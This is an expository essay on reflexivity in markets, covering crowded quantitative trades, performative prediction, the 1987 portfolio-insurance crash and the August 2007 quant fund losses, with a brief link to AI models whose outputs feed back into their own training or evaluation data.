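# When trading models move the markets they model: crowded strategies as a precedent for AI systems that influence their own data

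## How a trading strategy can change the prices it is trying to predict

In quantitative trading, a fund uses past prices and other data to build a statistical model that forecasts which assets will gain or lose value, then trades on the forecasts, often with little human judgement about individual orders. This approach assumes that the fund's own trading doesn't affect the prices in its data, which is close enough to true for a small fund. But when a fund's orders are large, or when many funds trade on similar forecasts, their trading causes some of the price moves in the data, and the next forecasts are based partly on those moves. This two-way link, in which beliefs or models about a market lead to actions that change the market, is usually called reflexivity.

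### Positions, leverage and price impact

An investor who is long a share owns it and gains when its price rises. To short a share, an investor borrows it and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less before returning it, so a short position gains when the price falls. Many quantitative funds hold both long and short positions. They often pick stocks by a factor, a trait that many stocks share, such as cheapness or recent gains. A fund that bets on cheapness buys cheap stocks and shorts expensive ones. It makes money if the cheap stocks do better than the expensive ones, whether or not the market rises.

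The differences in return are usually small, so funds borrow to magnify them. A long/short fund's leverage is the sum of its long and short positions divided by its own capital. A fund with $100 million of capital, $300 million long and $300 million short has leverage of 6. If its longs fall by 2% and its shorts rise by 2%, it loses $12 million, or 12% of its capital. Lenders may then demand more cash (a margin call). A fund that cannot find the cash has to unwind its portfolio quickly, selling what it bought and buying back what it sold short.

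Those trades move prices in turn. Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes, excluding the effects of news and unrelated trades. A buyer who wants more shares than are offered at the current price has to pay more for the rest. How much more depends on the stock's volatility and on the size of the order relative to the stock's usual daily trading volume. Impact grows roughly with the square root of that relative size. A trader's own footprint is the part of a price change caused by their orders. The shared footprint is the part caused by the combined orders of all traders who run the same or a similar strategy.

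A fund knows its own orders but mostly doesn't know anyone else's. This is a problem when trades are crowded, meaning that so much money is in similar positions that the holders' trades move prices against one another. Crowding depends on overlap, which is how much two portfolios hold, or two strategies trade, the same things in the same direction. Van Kralingen, Garlaschelli and colleagues needed confidential transaction reports from about 50 Dutch banks and investment firms to see who was trading alongside whom in *Crowded trades, market clustering, and price instability* (2020). For each pair of firms trading a stock, they counted how many other stocks both firms traded, and compared the total with what chance would produce. Stocks with more of this clustering had more extreme price moves, mainly upward ones. The pattern disappeared in stocks traded mostly by foreign investors, which they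 read as evidence that clustering causes the moves. But it may only mean that their measure works badly when most of the trades are missing from the data.

### An illustration with one fund

As a hypothetical example, suppose an asset would return 1% per period if a certain fund did not trade it. Each period, the fund takes the latest observed return as its estimate and buys in proportion to that estimate. Its buying raises the actual return by 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of estimated return.

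The fund starts with a correct estimate of 1%. It buys, and the asset returns 1.3%. The fund raises its estimate to 1.3% and buys more, and the return becomes 1 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 1.39%. The next values are 1.417% and 1.425%, and the steps keep shrinking. The estimate settles where the return it produces equals the estimate itself:

r = 1 + 0.3r, so r = 1 / (1 − 0.3) = 1.43%.

At this point the fund forecasts a return of 1.43% and observes 1.43%, so more data of the same sort will only confirm its estimate. Then the fund stops buying, perhaps because it has run out of money to invest, and the return falls to 1%, even though nothing outside the fund has changed. An analyst who had only the returns would see a drop of almost a third and might reasonably conclude that the market had changed.

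The size of the error depends on the 0.3. At 0.9, the estimate would settle at 10%, ten times the true return, and at 1 or above it would never settle. Ten funds that each contribute 0.03 would produce the same 1.43% estimate as one fund that contributes 0.3. If one of the ten subtracts the effect of its own trades, it removes about 0.04 points and concludes that the true return is 1.39%. The remaining 0.39 points of error come from the other nine funds' trades.

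The illustration generously assumes that the asset keeps the gains the buying produced. Real prices tend to partly reverse once the buying stops, so the asset's return would then drop below 1% for a while. Van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2024), in *Ponzi Funds*, estimated that about half of the first day's price impact disappears within five to ten days.

Van der Beck and colleagues studied a real counterpart of the 1.43% in 1,868 US exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) between 2019 and 2024. When investors put money into such a fund, it generally buys more of what it already holds. These purchases raise the prices of those stocks and therefore the fund's reported return, which draws in more money. One fund's holdings were 20 times the daily trading volume of the underlying stocks, so an inflow of 1% meant buying 20% of a normal day's volume. The fund's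 price quadrupled between March and August 2021 and collapsed soon after. Across the funds, the researchers found that flows and returns move together more closely when a fund's holdings are large relative to trading volume. This is what we would expect if the funds' purchases move prices, but not if good news lifts the stocks and attracts investors at the same time.

Investors chased the self-inflated part of past returns about as strongly as the rest, so they evidently could not tell the two apart. Self-inflated returns explained only 8% of the variation in returns over time, even among funds that were both large and concentrated, and investors chasing them accounted for only around 2% of all daily flows. The feedback also runs through outside investors, whereas in the illustration it runs through the fund's own forecasting model.

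### Three causes of a changed price record

A regime change could also have caused the fall from 1.43% to 1%. This is a lasting change in how prices behave that would have happened without the strategy's trades. A new tax might cause one, as might a central bank that starts setting interest rates differently. The illustration shows a temporary footprint, an effect that ends or reverses when the trading does. A third possibility is that the strategy's own growth causes a lasting change in the market.

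The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is a good example of the last of these. In the 1990s it bought less liquid or riskier assets with higher expected returns and shorted closely related safer ones, to collect the difference. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) describes how years of high profits led to copycat funds and imitators at the big investment banks. As more of them made the same trades, the spreads between the paired assets narrowed, along with everyone's profit margins. No single fund could have restored the old spreads by stopping, because the others would still have been trading. Anyone estimating returns in early 1998 had to treat the narrow spreads as a feature of the market.

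A regime change outlasts a strategy's trades and would have happened without them, while a temporary footprint is caused by the trades and fades after they stop. Either test is enough to tell these two apart, but a strategy can also cause a lasting change, and then the tests disagree. A fund that pauses its trading and watches for a reversal will take such a change for a regime change, while a researcher who estimates what the market would have done without the strategy will call it a footprint. The researcher is right that the strategy caused the change, and the fund is right that it should adapt to the new conditions, since they are not going away. But if the fund assumes that the strategy did not cause them, it will miss that the strategy's further growth, or a joint exit, can change them again. In the summer of 1998, the unwinding of trades similar to LTCM's drove prices against everyone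 who still held them, including LTCM's imitators.

Such changes also make the baseline unreliable, that is, the past period or reference data used to judge whether present behaviour is normal. If the strategy was already growing during the baseline period, comparing the present with that period understates the strategy's influence. A baseline from before the strategy began growing avoids this problem, but much else about the market will have been different then too.

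### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would cause activity that altered the outcome, and that reliable forecasting was therefore impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon in the same year showed that, under certain conditions, a public prediction can still come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the argument. Unlike a private prediction, a public one may affect events. Let P be the public prediction and R(P) the outcome after people have reacted to it. The prediction comes true if P = R(P). Suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and that R is continuous, so that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump. On a square with predictions along the bottom and outcomes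 up the side, the graph of R is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where the prediction equals the outcome.

The fund in the illustration doesn't publish its forecast, but acting on it has the same effect as publishing it. The fund's response function is R(P) = 1 + 0.3P, so the correct prediction is 1.43% if the fund acts on it (the public prediction) and 1% if it doesn't (the private prediction).

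Even when a correct prediction exists, a forecaster may be unable to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

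*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always learn, efficiently and from observed outcomes, to make predictions whose errors average out to nearly zero across a chosen set of checks, even if R is not continuous. But such predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an outcome is a coin toss whenever the forecast is 50%, and follows a known signal exactly whenever the forecast is anything else. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information, while one who followed the signal would be right every time. Perdomo adds that someone looking at the data might conclude that the predictor had no influence on it and was simply very good. This is a problem for a trading fund, which would normally rely on a good forecasting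 record as evidence that its model works.

Perdomo's result belongs to performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that drops the usual assumption that a model's predictions don't affect its data. A self-influencing AI system is a deployed model whose outputs change the data later used to evaluate, monitor or retrain it. In a lending example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), borrowers whom a model marks as likely to default pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. If the lender retrained the model on those defaults, the model would be a self-influencing system.

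### Soros, and whether reflexivity is only feedback

The hedge fund manager George Soros did much to popularize the word reflexivity in finance. *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from the propositions that people's views of a situation they take part in are always partly wrong, and that those views affect the situation through what people do. Thinking therefore has a cognitive function, to understand the world, and a manipulative function, to change it. When both operate at once, neither has a fixed starting point. The statement "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but saying "I love you" may change the other person's feelings, and their response may change the speaker's.

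Soros goes beyond price impact and argues that mispricing changes the fundamentals, the earnings and debts that prices are supposed to reflect. A company can improve its earnings per share by issuing shares at an inflated price. In a property boom, easy credit raises the value of buildings, higher values make the loans look safer, and lenders relax their standards. The trading itself produces these changes, which last at least until the boom turns.

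Soros reports the complaint that he is "merely stating the obvious", and agrees up to a point. A stronger objection is that reflexivity is just ordinary feedback, which engineers have studied for a long time. Beinhocker (2013) concedes part of this in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*. A room thermostat meets every basic condition he lists for reflexivity, because it has an environment, a goal, a way of sensing the temperature, a way of changing it, and a rule connecting the two. He does not count it as reflexive because its rule never changes and its surroundings are simple. In a reflexive system, participants revise their models, sometimes changing the structure as well as the settings, while other participants do the same. Predicting such a system therefore requires predicting how the models themselves will change.

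The reply is reasonable, but by Beinhocker's standard the fund that settles at 1.43% is hardly reflexive, since it only updates one number by a fixed rule. Ordinary feedback is enough to mislead it. The objection therefore leaves the practical problem of telling a footprint from a regime change largely intact, because the problem arises whether the process is called feedback or reflexivity. The stronger notion does add a reason to expect the 0.3 to change, as funds notice what is happening and redesign their strategies. The larger claim, that reflexivity predicts markets better than standard theory, has weaker support. Soros himself concedes that by Karl Popper's standards his theory is as pseudo-scientific as its rival, and he offers his trading record in its support.

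### Theories that make markets fit them, or stop fitting them

Sociologists call a more concrete version of this idea performativity. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's three grades of it: people use a model, using it changes their behaviour, or using it makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie calls the third grade Barnesian performativity.

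The standard example is the Black–Scholes model of options. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a set price on or before a given date, and the model calculates what that right should cost, given how much the asset's price fluctuates (its volatility). MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, call options traded 30–40% above the model's prices. One of the first traders to use the model telephoned Myron Scholes, one of its inventors, to say it was a joke. Scholes checked and told him that the model was right, so the options were overpriced and the trader could make money selling them. Other traders bought printed sheets of model prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same share that implied different volatilities, so they could buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one. This kind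 of trading shrinks the discrepancies that would have counted against the model, and the model went on to pass its main statistical tests.

MacKenzie and Bamford are careful about how much this proves, because the exchange opened at almost the same time as the model appeared, and competition among professional traders would have lowered prices even without the model. The sociologist Kieran Healy has a different worry. In *MacKenzie's Engine*, Healy (2006) argues that the standard for calling a theory performative may be too low, since markets consist of what people do and every economic practice is therefore performed in a trivial sense. The narrowing of the price discrepancies is the part of the story that meets a higher standard, because it can be linked to a particular trade and the pattern that trade would remove.

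Using a model can also make market prices fit it less well, which MacKenzie and Bamford call counterperformativity. Investors who followed hedging rules derived from Black–Scholes sold as prices fell, and their selling may have deepened the crash of October 1987, which was almost impossible under the model. The model requires implied volatilities to be flat across strike prices, but that pattern broke down after the crash and has not returned. If the hedging contributed, a trading strategy helped change the market in a way that has lasted for decades after the strategy's peak.

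### Endogenous risk

Danielsson and Shin built a theory of risk on the same feedback. They define endogenous risk as risk that comes from the reactions of market participants rather than from events outside the market. They illustrate it with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently moments after it opened on 10 June 2000 and had to close for more than 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, but when people walk at random their pushes should cancel out. Once the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same time, so the pushes added up and moved the bridge more. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, then increased sharply when ten more were added.

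Endogenous risk requires that people react to their environment and that their actions affect it. Danielsson and Shin think it reasonable to treat risk like roulette, in which bets do not affect the wheel and past spins are a fair guide, if traders hold diverse views and positions. They consider the market closer to poker, in which the players' actions affect the outcome, when most traders share one view and have similar positions. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes risk in terms similar to Grunberg and Modigliani's, as the fixed point at which the risk people perceive leads them to act in ways that produce that same amount of risk.

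Danielsson and Shin also discuss the dollar's fall against the yen in October 1998. Nearly everyone had expected the dollar to keep rising, and many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. On 7 and 8 October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 before recovering to 119. Over that week it lost roughly 15% against the yen and less than 2% against the German mark, while long-term bond yields outside Japan rose. We would expect these moves if investors were selling foreign bonds to repay yen loans, whereas a general loss of confidence in the dollar would have weakened it more against the mark. This explanation is still inferred from prices, since Danielsson and Shin had no record of who sold what.

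## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

The only evidence for the yen episode is prices, but for the US stock market crash of October 1987 there are also records of who sold. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% on Monday 19 October, and 31% over four trading days. President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady, usually known as the Brady Commission, which collected records of individual transactions from the exchanges. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) concluded that bad news started the decline and that a mechanical strategy called portfolio insurance then made it much worse.

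### An imitation of a put option

A put option is like a call option, but gives the right to sell at the set price instead of the right to buy. Someone who owns shares and a put on them keeps the gains if the shares rise, and is guaranteed a minimum value if they fall. In 1987, too few index puts traded for large investors to protect their portfolios this way, according to McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes*. Under the theory behind the Black–Scholes model, an investor can instead reproduce the payoff of shares plus a put by holding shares and cash and changing the mix as prices move.

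*An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987) gives a small example of portfolio insurance. A share costs $10 and rises or falls by 10% in each of two periods. Cash earns no interest, and an investor with $1,000 wants to finish with at least $900. The investor starts with 68.97 shares, worth $690, and $310 in cash. If the price falls to $9, the portfolio is worth $931, and the strategy requires the investor to sell half the shares for $310. That leaves 34.48 shares, worth $310, and $621 in cash. If the price falls again, to $8.10, the remaining shares are worth $279 and the portfolio is worth exactly $900. If the price had instead risen to $11 in the first period, the investor would have bought another 28 shares.

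The calculation assumes that the investor can sell at $9, which is safe enough for someone selling 34 shares. But suppose many investors follow the rule and their combined selling lowers the price each gets to $8.50. If the price then falls to $8.10, the portfolio is worth $883 and the guarantee has failed. This is the counterperformativity that MacKenzie and Bamford describe. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) wrote that every such programme depends on low trading costs and prices that move without gaps, and that the crash undermined both. Most programmes still delivered their minimum returns, but many did worse than their users expected.

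Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Their selling still reached the stock market through index arbitrageurs. When futures became cheap relative to the shares in the index, these traders bought the futures and sold the shares to profit from the difference.

### What the insurers sold

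The Task Force estimated that $60–90 billion of assets were under portfolio insurance, after more than fourfold growth during 1987. Under a typical model, insurers would sell over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. The market had fallen about 10% by the close on Friday 16 October, so insurers should have sold at least $12 billion of shares or futures, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly up to that point, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

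On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by floor traders for themselves. On the New York Stock Exchange, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of total sales of just under $21 billion. To follow their models, the insurers would have had to sell far more.

Some other sellers were reacting to the insurers. Hedge funds and other aggressive traders could estimate how much the models required the insurers to sell, see that the insurers were behind schedule, and sell first in the hope of buying back more cheaply. A few mutual funds also sold heavily because their customers were withdrawing money.

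The speed of the Dow's fall that day did not simply track how much insurers sold. Between 11:40 am and 2 pm, insurers sold about $2.2 billion of futures and shares, and the Dow fell by 190 points. It fell by almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter of stock trading, although insurers sold only about $660 million of futures in the final hour and a half of futures trading. By then, delays in the exchange's automated order system had driven away many arbitrageurs, who would have been buying futures. Futures prices fell far below share prices, which put off potential share buyers. The Task Force recommended trading halts coordinated across the two markets, a forerunner of the automatic pauses used in the flash crash of 2010.

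### Selling that looked like news

The main objection to blaming the insurers is that they sold little relative to the size of the market. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors whose firm sold portfolio insurance, raised it in 1988. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) quotes them asking whether sales of "1 in every 500 shares" could have caused a 20% fall.

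*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) helped to explain how something like this could happen. In the usual models, a fall in price makes shares a better bargain, so other investors buy and a modest sale has little effect. In Gennotte and Leland's model, prices also shape what investors expect. An investor who knows little about the value of shares treats a falling price as a sign that better-informed people are selling. The shares are cheaper but also appear to be worth less, so the investor buys fewer of them than in the usual models, and the market is much less liquid.

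Suppose a share trades at $100 when a wave of selling arrives. If the sellers have bad news, the share is worth $90, and if they are only following a portfolio insurance rule, it is still worth $100. Investors who think there is an 80% chance that the sellers have news will value the share at 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = $92. If they knew that the sellers were portfolio insurers, the price would have to fall only far enough to persuade someone to hold a few more shares, perhaps to $99.50. The same sale moves the price sixteen times as far when investors don't know the reason for it. The fall to $92 then triggers more insurance selling, which looks like more bad news.

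Portfolio insurance can make prices fall suddenly as well as far. *Hedging and market crashes*, a set of lecture slides by Krause, shows why with demand curves. Informed investors want more shares as the price falls, while hedgers want fewer. If there is enough hedging, total demand shrinks over some range of falling prices, and the market cannot settle within that range. When the price is at the top of the range, a small piece of bad news can send it straight to a level far below. In Gennotte and Leland's model, such a crash can happen even with relatively little hedging, because investors learn from prices. Other investors mistake the portfolio insurers' combined selling for evidence that shares are worth less. They can do so without panicking or behaving irrationally, since a price fall usually does contain some information.

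The same mistake may have inflated prices beforehand. Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, point out that portfolio insurers buy when prices rise. If other traders underestimate how much insurance there is, they take these purchases for good news and push prices too high. Prices fall when traders discover the true amount. If investors mistook insurance selling for bad news, prices should recover once they realise their mistake, but if they had earlier mistaken insurance buying for good news, part of the fall corrects that error and should last. According to the Task Force, insurance also raised prices because pension funds that adopted it typically moved more money into shares, expecting to be able to get out quickly.

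Before the crash, traders had discussed whether portfolio insurance might cause a meltdown, and some of them sold ahead of it. Both theories can still hold, because they require only that many potential buyers didn't know how much of the selling came from insurers. This seems very likely, since even the Task Force, with months of transaction records, could only say that between $60 billion and $90 billion was insured.

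### Hidden plans and "sunshine" trades

Grossman had identified this gap in information before the crash, in a paper for a June 1987 conference. If many investors want protection and buy traded puts, the price of puts goes up. Buyers can then see what the protection really costs, and some may decide against it. Everyone else can see from the higher price that a fall in the market would set off heavy selling, so people with spare capital can get ready to buy. An imitated put has no market price, so other investors don't learn of the plan to sell until the selling starts.

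In Grossman's model, a fraction f of investors adopts portfolio insurance at the first date, while other traders decide how much capital M to keep available for buying after temporary falls. News arrives at the second date, and the investors using insurance trade. By the third date, the price again depends only on fundamentals. Volatility at the second date is higher when f is large and lower when M is large, but the traders must choose M without knowing f. If nobody uses insurance half the time and most investors use it the other half, the traders set aside an amount suited to the average case, which sits idle when nobody uses insurance and is far too small when most investors do.

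The broker Kidder Peabody was already using one remedy, known as sunshine trading, in which it announced some of Leland and Rubinstein's trades in advance. Most large traders try to hide their orders, but an insurer following a formula has no private information to protect, and benefits if others know that. Exchange rules against prearranged trades prevented Kidder Peabody from fully announcing the trades. Grossman suggested that exchanges should also add up voluntarily submitted orders to sell at lower prices and publish the totals for each level of the index. Potential buyers could then see in advance how much selling a fall would trigger. *Market opacity and fragility* (2025) supports the general idea with a model in which access to information about order flow lets more traders supply liquidity, which helps the market absorb risk.

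I'm less sure the remedy would have worked in October 1987.

The aggressive traders who worked out the insurers' plans had a weekend to prepare, and many sold ahead of the insurers. When insurers announce their sales in advance, such traders learn of them along with potential buyers, so an announcement helps only if enough buyers have capital ready. Grossman did not claim that portfolio insurance had already made markets more volatile, and he recommended careful measurement before anyone adopted his proposals.

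### Falls in markets with little portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice, but the crash was worldwide. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month. The US fall was the fifth smallest when measured in local currencies. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls, whereas we would expect larger ones if such trading had been the main cause. The best predictor of a country's fall was its beta, which measures how strongly its market normally moves with a world index.

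Roll's comparison is good evidence that a market could crash without much portfolio insurance of its own, but weaker evidence that American portfolio insurers didn't matter, because the 23 markets were not independent. Beta helps to explain why some countries fell further than others once the world index had dropped, but not why the index dropped. Several Asian markets fell sharply on 19 October before New York opened, and London was down 10% by midday. But New York had already fallen by about 10% over the previous three trading days, with insurers selling more each day, and the Task Force notes that US markets tended to lead the others. Some of the selling in London came from American mutual fund managers trying to sell before New York opened on Monday. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a worldwide shock from an American fall that spread.

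In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors in the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Shiller (1988) reports a survey of investors conducted just after the crash, with replies from 605 individuals and 284 institutions. Only 5.5% of the institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% of institutions and 10.1% of wealthy individuals said they had some kind of stop-loss policy, a plan to sell if prices fell far enough. Shiller argues that portfolio insurance mostly formalised an old habit, and that some of its users would have sold anyway.

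The 5.5% figure is a share of institutions, not of money, so it is compatible with a few portfolio insurers accounting for over 40% of futures volume. The stop-loss figures are more important because they suggest that more people sold because prices had fallen than used the models. A count of portfolio insurers' trades would miss those other sellers.

Shiller also found little sign that investors were responding to the news the Task Force had singled out. No individuals and only three institutions mentioned the proposed tax on takeovers. About a third of individuals and half of institutions had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the few days before the crash. These findings support the view that investors were reacting to falling prices, but many of them may have feared a repeat of 1929. In Gennotte and Leland's model, investors calmly infer from falling prices that someone else has bad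 news.

### How much of the fall the strategy can explain

Estimates of how much portfolio insurers' selling lowered prices differ widely because they depend on how far a given sale moves the whole market. Kyle and Obizhaeva count $13.75 billion of sales by portfolio insurers over four days, about 67% of a normal day's combined trading in shares and futures. On the conventional assumption that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, these sales would have caused a fall of 0.63%. The square-root rule for price impact gives about 1.1%. The Dow fell by 32% from the Wednesday morning to its low on the following Tuesday.

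Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that these methods go wrong by treating a day in the index market like a day in a single stock. Trading ideas arrive about 225 times as fast in the whole market as in a smaller stock, so they compare selling 5% of a day's volume in the index with selling 5% of daily volume in the stock for 225 days in a row. In their formula, the percentage impact of selling a quantity Q is proportional to

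σ × (Q / V) × W^(1/3),

where V is daily volume, σ is daily volatility, and W is volatility multiplied by the dollar value of daily trading. The last term makes the same fraction of daily volume more damaging in a larger market. Using data on orders in individual stocks from 2001 to 2005 to set the scale, they estimate that the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by 11.9–16.8%, or between about a third and a half of the actual fall.

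On these numbers, a spiral also seems to have been possible. With $60 billion insured and 20% of it for sale after a 10% fall, insurers would have to sell another $1.2 billion for each further fall of 1%. On Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimates, that selling would lower prices by another 1.1–1.6%. This is a feedback of more than 1, at which the process in the single-fund illustration never settles. On the conventional estimate, the feedback is only about 0.05, and an initial fall of 10% would grow to 10.6%. The insurers weakened any spiral by selling much less than their models required.

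The high estimate deserves some caution. It extends results from single stocks to a market far larger than any of them. It also assumes that impact grows in proportion to the size of a sale, although the square-root rule fits ordinary large orders reasonably well. The same formula predicts a 46% fall in the crash of October 1929, when prices fell 25%. Kyle also worked on the Brady Commission's staff.

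Other researchers disagree widely about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash* (Baigent and Massaro, 2005) calls it the only plausible explanation for the size and sequence of the falls. *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash* (Wigmore, 1998) instead describes panic selling by the public, foreigners and institutions over high valuations, interest rates and policy disputes. The trading records make an effect as small as 1% hard to believe, given the insurers' share of futures selling and the traders who sold because of them. A reasonable but rough estimate of their direct effect is a third to a half of the US fall. This leaves out sales by people who copied the insurers, anticipated them or mistook them for informed sellers, and there is no record of how many of the other sellers did so.

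## The quantitative hedge fund losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suffered record losses, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose by about 1.5%. This made the trouble harder to see from a market index than in 1987, when portfolio insurers sold the market as a whole and anyone watching the Dow could see that something was wrong.

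Most of these funds picked stocks with statistical models and were market-neutral, meaning they held long and short positions of about equal size so that a general rise or fall in shares would affect them little. Khandani and Lo's *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) cites press reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. Other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses on the first two bad days.

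The Brady Commission had the exchanges' transaction records, but hedge funds and their lenders keep theirs secret. Khandani and Lo therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type as the funds' and calculated how it would have performed that week.

### A strategy that buys yesterday's losers

Each day, the test strategy buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. Its position in stock i is

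w_i = −(1/N) × (R_i − R_m),

where R_i is the stock's return on the previous day, R_m is the average return of all the stocks, and N is the number of stocks.

Suppose there are only three stocks, and yesterday A fell 2%, B rose 1% and C rose 4%. The average is 1%, so the formula gives +1% for A, 0 for B and −1% for C. The strategy buys A, shorts the same amount of C and takes no position in B. With $100 in each position, it makes $1 if A then rises 0.5% and C falls 0.5%. US rules require most investors to put up at least $100 of capital for these two positions, so the return on that minimum is 1%. Khandani and Lo call this the unleveraged return, although the long and short positions together are twice the capital.

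The strategy makes money when prices bounce back. Someone who sells A in a hurry pushes its price down, the strategy buys, and the price recovers once the seller has finished. Traditional market makers, who stand ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, earn some of their profits this way. But if a large fund takes several days to sell A and buy back C, A keeps falling, C keeps rising, and the strategy loses on both. A run of losses therefore suggests that someone is liquidating a large portfolio, whether or not the strategy is a good investment in itself.

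### The week of 6 August

Khandani and Lo applied the formula to about 3,600 US stocks. They also calculated the returns with leverage of 8, which they thought realistic for such funds. The last two columns of the table use these leveraged returns to follow a hypothetical fund that starts the week with $100 of capital and keeps its position sizes fixed.

| Day | S&P 500 | Test strategy, unleveraged | Test strategy, leverage of 8 | Fund that holds on | Fund that closes its positions on Thursday evening |
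|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% | $102.0 | $102.0 |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% | $97.4 | $97.4 |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% | $86.0 | $86.0 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.6 | $74.6 |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% | $98.3 | $74.6 |

The fund that held on lost an unremarkable 1.7% over the week. The fund that closed its positions on Thursday evening lost 25%, because it took all the losses and missed the recovery. A fund that halved its positions on Wednesday evening would have finished with about $92.

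Whether a fund could hold its positions depended partly on its leverage, which rose as it lost money. The fund in this example starts with $100 of capital, $400 of long positions and $400 of short positions. By Thursday evening it still has about $800 of positions but only $74.6 of capital, so its leverage has risen from 8 to nearly 11. To get back to 8, it would have to close about a quarter of its portfolio. A lender who enforces a leverage limit therefore makes the fund close positions just after prices have moved against it. A fund that reset its leverage to 8 every evening would have lost 5.5% over the week, about 4 percentage points more than the fund that left its positions alone.

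Little of this was visible in weekly or monthly returns. The unleveraged test strategy lost 0.43% over the whole week. An index of equity market-neutral hedge funds lost 0.39% in August, although the index excludes funds that don't report their results.

### Falling returns and rising leverage

The test strategy had been getting less profitable for years. Its average daily return was 1.38% in 1995, 0.57% in 1998, 0.44% in 2000, 0.15% in 2006 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Nobody could have earned the early returns, because they ignore trading costs and would require rebalancing more than 4,700 stocks every day, but they are useful for comparing years.

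Over the same period, much more money went into strategies of this type. In the hedge fund database that Khandani and Lo used, the average equity long/short or market-neutral fund grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007, and these funds together held over $160 billion at the start of 2007. Another $75 billion was in "130/30" funds, which hold $130 of long positions and $30 of short positions for every $100 invested and often pick stocks by similar methods.

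Part of the fall in returns was probably a lasting change that the strategies themselves caused, much as LTCM's imitators had narrowed the spreads they were all trying to collect. When more funds compete to buy a stock that someone is selling in a hurry, its price falls less and each fund earns less from the recovery. Some of the fall had other causes. The smallest price step on most US exchanges fell from 12.5 cents in 1995 to one cent after 2001, which reduced what anyone could earn by acting as an intermediary between buyers and sellers. Trading technology also improved, and the market became less volatile. Khandani and Lo do not try to measure how much each cause contributed.

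Funds could make up for lower returns by borrowing more. The leverage needed to match the strategy's 1998 return is

2 × (average daily return in 1998) / (average daily return in the later year).

For 2007 this is 2 × 0.57 / 0.13, or nearly 9, and for 2006 it is nearly 8. Khandani and Lo used the 2006 figure in their simulation because nobody at the start of 2007 could have known that year's average return. These figures are estimates of what funds would have needed, not records of what they borrowed.

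A fund that noticed the problem couldn't solve it alone. If all funds reduced their leverage, a sudden liquidation would do less damage. But any fund could then attract investors by quietly raising its leverage and reporting higher returns than its competitors. Khandani and Lo compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by breaking an agreement that benefits the whole group. They expect competition to push managers and their lenders into an "arms race" of rising leverage.

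### Calm prices and contaminated baselines

The strategies may also have made the higher leverage look safe. A fund that buys falling stocks and shorts rising ones dampens both moves. With enough money in such trades, volatility falls across the market. Risk estimates based on past volatility then fall too, so funds can hold larger positions without breaking their own limits.

The test strategy's volatility can be measured by the standard deviation of its daily return, which is roughly the size of a typical deviation from the average. Without leverage, this fell from 1.68% in 2000 to 0.52% in 2006. A fund that limited its daily standard deviation to about 2.1% of its capital could therefore use leverage of about 2.5 at the 2000 level of volatility and 8 at the 2006 level. If volatility returned to its 2000 level while the fund's leverage was still 8, its daily standard deviation would be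 6.7%, more than three times its limit.

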